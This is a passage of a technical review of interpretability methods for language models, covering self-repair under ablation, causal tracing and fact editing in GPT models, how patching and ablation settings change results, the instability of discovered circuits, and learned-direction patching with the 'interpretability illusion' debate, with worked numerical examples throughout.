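Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found compensation that involves no later component. An attention head calculates a score for each position, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the other weights.

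In their example, the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values copied from them are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Removing the first score shifts its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing the second score instead has the same result. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

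Gradients miss this as well. Write sⱼ for the weight on position j and gⱼ for how much the output changes per unit of that weight. The gradient for the score at position j is

sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

For the first position, this is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, even though half of the output comes from that position. The gradient will be near zero whenever the positions that share the weight hold equivalent information.

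Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven language models and found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose to get a countable set. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

This mechanism hides the importance of earlier components that determine where a head attends. Ablating one of these components may have no visible effect because the head moves its attention to another position with the same information. The mechanism doesn't hide the importance of the head itself, because ablating the whole head also removes its softmax.

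### Is anything being repaired?

Rescaling and softmax compensate because of how their arithmetic works, not because they were built as safeguards. Rushing and Nanda suspect that other cases of self-repair may also be by-products of putting a network into states it never normally reaches. One version of this suspicion is that any sufficiently large disturbance would provoke the same reaction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests this in a vision model that combines attention with another type of layer. It compares ablations with disturbances of the same size at the same position that are unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

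Rushing and Nanda's own explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, is more speculative. It holds that each layer makes a small correction to a draft of the final answer, and that heads in several layers can make the same correction. The first head to make it also leaves a signal that it has been made. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head makes the correction.

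They tested part of this by adding a head's output back into its own input. In GPT-2 Medium, one head's contribution then fell in proportion to the amount added, as if the head wrote less when its output was already present. In GPT-2 small, they gave the backup heads the same input state that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. They also mention, as anecdotal evidence against the hypothesis, that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, don't seem to be repaired.

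### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation studies could not have settled what self-repair is, because each compares only two states, with the component and without it. A later component might switch on when something is missing, or it might always respond in proportion to its input, and both can give the same two readings. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to vary the signal gradually.

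The researchers asked four language models whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin, the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

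They then set the core to chosen values between and beyond the ones it takes on the two partner statements. The dose is the position on that scale:

dose = (value − midpoint) / (half the difference between the normal value and the partner's value)

A dose of +1 leaves the core as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Next they measured what a later component contributes at each dose, by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement and recording how far the margin falls. A negative contribution means that the component is working against the right verdict. Their proposed law is

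contribution = own + gamma × dose

"Own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and gamma is how strongly it responds to the core. They call a component with negative gamma a counterweight and one with positive gamma a relay.

Neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B is one of the strongest counterweights, with own = −1.79 and gamma = −1.162. At a dose of +1, the line gives −1.79 − 1.162 = −2.95, so this neuron lowers the margin by almost 3 in the intact model. The table compares the line with the measurements.

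| Dose | Contribution from the line | Measured, true statements | Measured, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.95 | −2.86 | −2.88 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| −3 | +1.70 | +2.93 | +3.22 |
| −7 | +6.34 | +4.08 | +4.65 |

From +1 to −1 the neuron never helps, but it does less harm as the core's signal weakens and then reverses. An experimenter who saw only the margin would record this as repair. Beyond −1, where the core takes values it doesn't have on either statement, the neuron's contribution turns positive but no longer follows the line and levels off. Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses from −1 to +1.

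The same scale may explain the noise in earlier studies. Suppose the core's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 2 and half the difference is 1. Zero ablation gives the true statement a dose of (0 − 2)/1 = −2, which overshoots the false statement. Replacing the value with one from another true statement gives about +1 and removes nothing, while a value from a false statement gives about −1. Mean ablation gives 0 on average if the dataset is balanced, but for some pairs of statements the actual dose was as large as 5.1. The amount removed therefore differs from prompt to prompt, even though the experimenter believes it is the same each time. Ahmad and colleagues derive this from the line and don't rerun Rushing and Nanda's experiment, so it is only a possible cause of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw.

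### How well the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, selected because their weights showed that their output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" and "fake". The slope gamma was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off. The 68 components respond to the core, but not necessarily in a straight line, because the test only checked whether the slope differed from zero.

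Better evidence for the line comes from doses of +½ and −½, which the researchers ran after fixing their fits using doses of +1, 0 and −1. At the half doses, the lines explained between 65% of the variance (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama). The fits let "own" differ between true and false statements. When "own" had a single value for both, the prediction for Mistral was worse than guessing each component's average.

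These doses lie between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve would predict them reasonably well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's error on the same points, so the appendix says that the test shows a smooth response but doesn't favour a straight line over other smooth forms. This still counts against a sharp switch in these components, because the response would then have stayed flat down to some dose and jumped.

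Some evidence also suggests that gamma reflects fixed connections in the network. The researchers used the weights alone to compare the direction in which the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. Better-aligned components tended to have larger gammas, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. However, alignment doesn't predict the sign of gamma, and it predicts a component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the size of gamma.

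To see whether the law extends beyond true and false, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit and measured the circuit's ten heads in the two layers above. Seven heads followed the law, all of them counterweights. The copy-suppression head, 10.7, had the steepest slope at −0.886, seven times the next steepest. Two backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth head, 11.10, responded nonlinearly, but its response became linear once the researchers also controlled 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the core's signal.

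### Counterweights and backups

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair happens when a component that opposes the core weakens, and that the network recruits nothing new. The evidence is strong for the Qwen neuron, which lowers the margin by nearly 3 while the core is still intact. The conclusion also fits McDougall and colleagues' findings on head 10.7 and the erasing layers and neurons in the other studies. Rushing and Nanda found a head that weakened in proportion to its own added output, which is another sign that such responses are graded.

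But a negative gamma does not by itself show that a component was working against the answer. In the table of the two networks with P and N, take the value of P as the dose. N contributes −0.7 × P when it is an eraser and 0.7 − 0.7 × P when it is a backup. Both are straight lines with gamma = −0.7, and they differ only in "own", which is 0 for the eraser and 0.7 for the backup. A dormant backup that takes over gradually therefore fits the law exactly and counts as a counterweight under the definition.

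Both kinds occur in the data. One component in Mistral has own = 0.302 and gamma = −0.083, so it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and more as the core's signal weakens. Head 10.0, one of the seven counterweights in GPT-2 small, is a name mover that raises the logit of the correct name.

The before-and-after scores from conditional co-ablation also suggest that the backups are not erasers. An eraser would score low because its effect would shrink once the name movers were gone, but Gong and colleagues found the documented backups near the top of the ranking. This evidence is only suggestive, because a head that pushes against the right name can also score highly. The dose law describes well how backups in GPT-2 small respond, but it doesn't show that they oppose the right answer.

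The disagreement over renormalization is smaller than it first appears. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the change in three leading counterweights, one in each of three models, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the two experiments change the network in different ways. Replacing the core's value with its partner's need not shrink the state, whereas deleting a head usually does, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that deletion experiments have to control for rescaling.

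The larger uncertainty is how far a result from one true/false task extends. Every later component can be measured on a single scale when the verdict has two options, but with three or more, the dose depends on which component is reading the signal. A plan usually involves a choice among many moves or words. The researchers also read the answer at one position and selected components whose output was already about truth and falsity. They say in their appendix that the experiments don't rule out components that are insensitive to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

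### Reading a small ablation effect

On any of these accounts, a small total effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may even compensate more fully for the loss of its more important components. If so, an automated search that first removes the components with the smallest total effects could discard some that contribute heavily to the intact network's output.

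Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits. Such a search only has to decide whether a component belongs, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so most of the important ones would still stand out even if self-repair hid part of their effect. But self-repair can cause mistakes near the cut-off. If 70% of a head's contribution of 1.0 is repaired, the head scores 0.3 and ranks below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.4.

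Holding the rescaling factor fixed during an ablation removes one source of compensation. Comparing direct and total effects can reveal others, but only for components that directly affect the output. A component that stores an intermediate result, such as a plan, may have no direct effect, and Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace missing intermediate information as well as missing logits.

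## Facts in GPT models: how the settings of a patching experiment move the answer

Self-repair inside the network can change the result of a patching experiment, and so can the researcher's choices about how to corrupt the input, how to score the output and how much to restore at once. The effect of these choices is best documented in the search for where GPT models store facts.

### Causal tracing

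In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They collected 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They corrupted a run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restored one state at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

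The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. As expected, restoring late states at the end of the prompt recovered much of the loss. Surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name also raised the probability. Restoring the whole state there at layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed.

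To find out which type of layer was responsible, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer had "generally negligible effects", so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. The MLP effect at the subject's last token peaked at 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

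Another test supports a role for the MLPs. When a state was restored but the MLPs at that token were frozen at their corrupted outputs, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers mostly kept it. The pattern was the same with other noise distributions and with an extra corrupted token, but all of these checks used random noise.

### Random noise or a swapped subject

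Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one ("The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum"). They used 145 pairs of facts and restored a window of five MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hard to see with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

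A swapped prompt is ordinary text, but noise gives the network embeddings that never occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda checked whether noise damages GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers give the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap they attend just as strongly to the other name, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention brought back the whole margin after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had evidently disrupted something else as well.

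This doesn't make the peak an illusion, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that it is one. The peak may be weaker after a swap partly because the restored layers have to outweigh the consistent information about the Colosseum that is still in the network. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate the peak. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, swapping numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

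The choice of which words to corrupt matters too. Tests that changed only the second "John" in the indirect-object sentences missed at least two of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead, most versions of the test found all three.

### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues scored each patch by the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda also used the logit difference, the margin between the right answer and a wrong one. For each score, they divided the total MLP effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens.

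| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token dominates when the score is a probability. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens matter more.

The formula that converts logits into probabilities can produce such a gap. With only two possible answers, a logit difference of d gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Suppose d is −4 in the corrupted run, which gives a probability of 1.8%. A patch that adds 2 to d raises the probability to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points. A patch that adds 4 raises it to 50%, a gain of 48.2 points. The second patch's effect is twice as large in logit difference but almost five times as large in probability, so a modest peak in logit difference becomes a steep one in probability.

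Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability can't fall below zero. After a swap in the indirect-object task, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, which left almost no room for a patch to lower it, and the measure missed one of the two negative name movers, 11.10. After a stronger corruption, with three unrelated names, the probability was 0.0005 and the measure missed both, although logit difference still found them. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping words and measuring logit difference where the task allows.

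### One layer or a window

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers together because single layers did so little. To measure what joint restoration adds, Zhang and Nanda also restored each MLP layer alone and summed the effects across each window. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured the effect in probability, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the sums for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Single layers showed only a weak peak, around layer 15.

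Part of the excess can come from measuring the score in probabilities. In the two-answer example, suppose two layers each add 2 to d. Restoring either one alone gains 10.1 points, so the separate gains sum to 20.2. Restoring both together gains 48.2, even though the layers' effects simply add until d is converted to a probability.

That can't be the whole explanation, since joint restoration usually exceeded the sum by at least 20% whichever score Zhang and Nanda used. Layers can also interact inside the network. Suppose three layers each supply 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component passes on only what exceeds a threshold:

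y = max(0, a + b + c − 0.5)

Restoring any one of the three layers alone gives 0.5, so the single effects add up to 1.5. Restoring all three together gives 2.5, or 1.67 times that sum. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the effect of a joint patch always equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more of the patched components. Here each of the three pairs contributes 0.5 and the triple contributes −0.5, so the total is 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5.

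A window's effect is therefore the combined effect of restoring all the layers in it. The peak centred on layer 17 came from restoring layers 13 to 22, so it doesn't show that layer 17 matters more than its neighbours. Windows near either end of the network also contain fewer layers, which lowers the ends of the curve relative to the middle.

But testing single layers can mislead in the opposite direction. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". By that rule, the negligible single-layer effects would have ruled out each MLP layer in turn. If the threshold in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, each layer alone would have no effect, though the three together supply what the output needs.

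### How corruption changes the ranking of heads

The same mathematics links the choice of corruption to the gap between noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that for a single component

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is how much a component's effect changes when the rest of the network receives the clean input instead of the corrupted one. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has an effect of 2.575 under denoising but only 0.294 under noising, an interaction of −2.281. The head ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. The heads that detect the repeated name have almost no effect under denoising but a substantial one under noising.

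The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the corruption moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. The two patching directions therefore tend to agree more closely when the corruption is milder. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the indirect-object sentences, the two directions' rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

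The two directions can agree and still miss parts of the circuit. With swapped names, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, though one of them ranked second with unrelated names. The swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so the comparison misses much of the mechanism that detects repeats.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by editing the model. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix in one MLP layer as a lookup table, with a key for each subject and a value that encodes facts about it. ROME changes the matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" retrieves a value that makes the model answer "Paris", while changing other entries as little as possible. The edits worked, which the researchers took as support for the location they had traced.

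If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. At layer 6, where ROME edits to that model are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

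These figures need some care because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added no more than about 3 percentage points. Tracing added most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is the task closest to tracing.

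Hase and colleagues argue that tracing still shows where a representation carries information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers supply. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes the place where information takes effect from the weights that supply it. On this view, a successful edit is weak evidence for a localization claim, because the same edit might have succeeded almost anywhere.

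### What to put in a component's place

Ablation raises the same problem, because the researcher has to choose a replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the network's performance. It deletes what the component had computed about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also cause what they call spoofing, by inserting something misleading that makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state it never encountered in training.

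Their remedy is to replace the component's output with the single constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss when the component always outputs a

Zeros, means and resampled values carry no more information about the current input than this constant does. They also can't give a lower average loss, because the average loss over several replacement values can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Any extra loss they cause must therefore come from spoofing.

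On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, most of the loss that the standard methods measured for a typical component came from the replacement. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much loss as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation would also avoid the mistake with Yavuz's capital-city neurons, because the constant would preserve the fixed quantity that zeroing removed. But it doesn't prevent self-repair, because later components can still react.

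Li and Janson then repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject with an optimized constant instead of adding noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas with noise no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with constants. Removing the noise therefore concentrated the effect in the later attention layers, although swapping subjects had flattened the MLP peak. But Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each site to maximize recovery there, so each figure obtained with constants is closer to a best case than a typical one.

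### Scoring a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the margin when everything outside it was ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score with other reasonable settings and got results ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of means lowered it, as did ablating at every token position.

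The score even depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same kind of gap in real data. Scores for individual prompts also varied so widely that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the prompts.

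Miller and colleagues trace the problem to the question being asked. They studied a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the connection seems essential. They conclude that the correct circuit depends on the ablation as well as the prompts. When the circuit and the ablation matched, three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

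The choice of ablation method also affects how well Wang and colleagues' circuit compares with other circuits. Li and Janson found that under the older methods, smaller circuits could achieve about 85% lower loss than that circuit, but under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%.

Heads outside the circuit can also change the result. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues resampled the circuit's 26 heads, the margin fell by 4.75, but when they resampled all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit is working, but push the output towards the wrong name when it is not.

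### Whether another researcher would find the same circuit

Automatic searches use patching scores, or fast estimates of them, to select a set of connections called a circuit, and small differences in the scores can change the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and found that they varied widely from one sentence to the next. Resampling the data, rewording the prompts or changing the search settings produced very different circuits.

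*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the same model and task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. Early layers dominated in 48% of the circuits, late layers in 44% and middle layers in the rest, so two researchers with defensible settings could easily publish opposite claims about which layers matter most.

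The disagreement comes partly from differences in circuit size, since some settings select ten connections and others select thousands. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs had different dominant layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. Just over half of the circuits came from one of the four scoring metrics, so the percentages depend on the mix of settings as well as on the model.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that different circuits might still describe one computation. It cites work on Pythia models in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Mahale tested this objection by comparing how the circuits behaved and found agreement barely above chance, which counts against the objection for these circuits.

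Some of the instability is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified estimator gives more consistent circuits when the data are resampled. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so pooling templates mixes several circuits together. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) achieved over 95% overlap between runs with different random seeds. But repeating one procedure reliably is easier than getting different procedures to agree. In Mahale's grid, 73.2% of circuit pairs led to different conclusions about layers and size. Fixing the random seed, which selected the prompts, reduced this only to 73.1%, while fixing the metric reduced it to 59.4%.

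## Learned directions that change behaviour more than the whole state does

The patching experiments on facts copied whole states or the outputs of whole layers. But a state holds many pieces of information, and a network may store one of them, such as which of two names came first, in a direction that combines hundreds of neurons. Researchers therefore also patch along single directions, which they often find by training. The choice of training objective can then also change the result. Some learned directions change the output more than copying the whole state does, although copying the whole state also copies everything along the direction.

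### Learning which direction to patch

Patching along a direction uses a base run, which the patch changes, and a source run, which supplies the new value. The direction v is a list of weights, scaled so that its length is 1. A state's projection onto v is the weighted sum of its numbers. The patch gives the base state the source state's projection and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was:

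patched state = base state + (source projection − base projection) × v

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a way to learn such directions. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with an intermediate variable. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the algorithm gives the answer that would result if this variable took its value from the source and everything else came from the base. DAS then rotates the network's state on the base input, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source input, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the patched network gives the algorithm's answer as often as possible. It usually does this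 by minimising cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of that answer rises. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to also learn how many directions to swap.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They then tested whether the network first determines if each pair matches. When they swapped groups of individual neurons, the network gave the answer this hypothesis predicts at most 73% of the time. This figure, called interchange accuracy, reached 100% when they used learned directions instead.

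Directions with a perfect score may not represent what they seem to. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a set of directions that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The set's interchange accuracy was also 100%. But a second round of training split it almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so it encoded the words themselves rather than the relation between them.

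Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights. It achieved nothing in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden state was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a larger network gives the search more accidental structure to exploit.

### A dormant pathway in three units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a direction can pass such a test without being part of the network's normal computation. Their smallest example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

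h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Unit h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, because it would affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
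| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The mixed direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source state differs from the base state by (4, 0, 4), so its projection onto this direction is larger by 4/√2, and the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The difference in h₁ therefore moves h₂ to 2, a value it never takes on any input. The output becomes 5, as it would if the input had changed.

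MLP layers have plenty of room for such mixtures. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its internal state are disconnected from all later computation.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect-object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from either the first or the second name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream just after it. They measured the percentage of the margin that each patch removed. Above 100%, the model favours the wrong name on average, and below zero, the patch has increased the margin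 for the right one.

| What the patch copies | Margin removed, MLP | Answers flipped, MLP | Margin removed, residual stream | Answers flipped, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying only the learned direction in the MLP removes almost half the margin, while copying the entire state slightly increases it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself eliminates most of the direction's effect. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect in the same test, but the part removed there is "disconnected" only in the sense that the three name movers do not use it to direct their attention.

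The test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates, so simple overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. A set of 100 directions also removed 62% of the margin, which shows that the effect isn't limited to single directions. The most telling check replaced the MLP's weights with random ones for the patch. DAS then found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect depends more on the layer's position in the network than on anything the layer learned.

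Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, and they connect it to ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues. In layers 20 to 35, a patch-like change along one direction closely approximates a ROME edit, but fails almost completely without its disconnected part. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing shows little effect.

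### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal, would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Raising h₃ by 0.8 while lowering h₂ by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ has a disconnected part too. Subtracting that part from h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so by this measure h₃ keeps 20% of its effect.

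That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then gives the full output of 5. But rescaling doesn't improve the test in this network, because the mixed direction also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than h₃ keeps. Makelov and colleagues had noted that the labels are artificial in such a small network, since rotating the coordinates lets the mixed direction take over the role of h₃. They argue that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to blend the MLP with the residual stream, which would be a less principled explanation.

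The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Wu and colleagues regard an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find any structure, and point out that a margin can halve without changing an answer, as when a probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that single components rarely control an answer, and that three components with an effect this large would flip it. Wu and colleagues' own results support Makelov and colleagues on this point. When they ran DAS on each head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carriers of the position signal. A low accuracy for one component is therefore weak evidence that the component doesn't matter.

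Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. It could do that without representing anything about facts in general.

Wu and colleagues reran the indirect-object experiment and got similar accuracies, so the disagreement is about how to interpret the results. The MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might separate them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in every MLP layer between two communicating components. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such cancellation as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

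Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which shares an author with the reply. They show that many interventions, including DAS, produce states unlike any that occur naturally. Some of these differences are harmless because later layers don't respond to them, while others activate hidden pathways and can seem to confirm a false hypothesis. Whether a difference is harmless depends partly on the claim the researcher wants to make. Grant and colleagues also added a term to the training objective to keep patched states closer to natural ones, which worked in a language model with 7 billion weights without lowering accuracy.

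### When the rest of the state pulls back

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned effect with the effect of whole-state patching, which copies the entire source state at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no training, so its effect cannot come from a training objective. They call a learned effect inflated when it is larger than the whole-state effect.

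Copying part of a state can change the output more than copying the whole state, because the parts can have opposing effects. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the output is the first minus the second, and switching to the source input raises the first by 3 and the second by 2. Copying only the first number from the source raises the output by 3, and copying only the second lowers it by 2. Copying both raises it by 1, a third of the effect of copying the first number alone.

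In the general rule, Δ is the difference between the source and base states, and w is the gradient, which is how much the output changes per unit change in each number in the state. A dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

effect of the whole state ≈ w · Δ

effect of direction d ≈ (w · d) × (d · Δ)

If perpendicular directions together cover the whole state, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of changing the whole state. Changing only some of the directions therefore has a larger effect than changing them all exactly when the combined effect of the rest is negative. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this "to first order", treating the output as a linear function of the change in the state.

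The part of the state change with the opposite effect need not be a second feature. Suppose the input changes only the first of two numbers, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output is their sum, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w adds about (0.85, 0.35), which changes the output by 1.21, because it also raises the second number, which the input never changes. Patching the remaining direction would lower that number again, for a net effect of −0.21.

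If the output depends only on the second number, w = (0, 1) and the whole state has no effect. The halfway direction adds (0.5, 0.5), so its effect is 0.5. This is Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway, which therefore comes from the same geometry as the milder excess.

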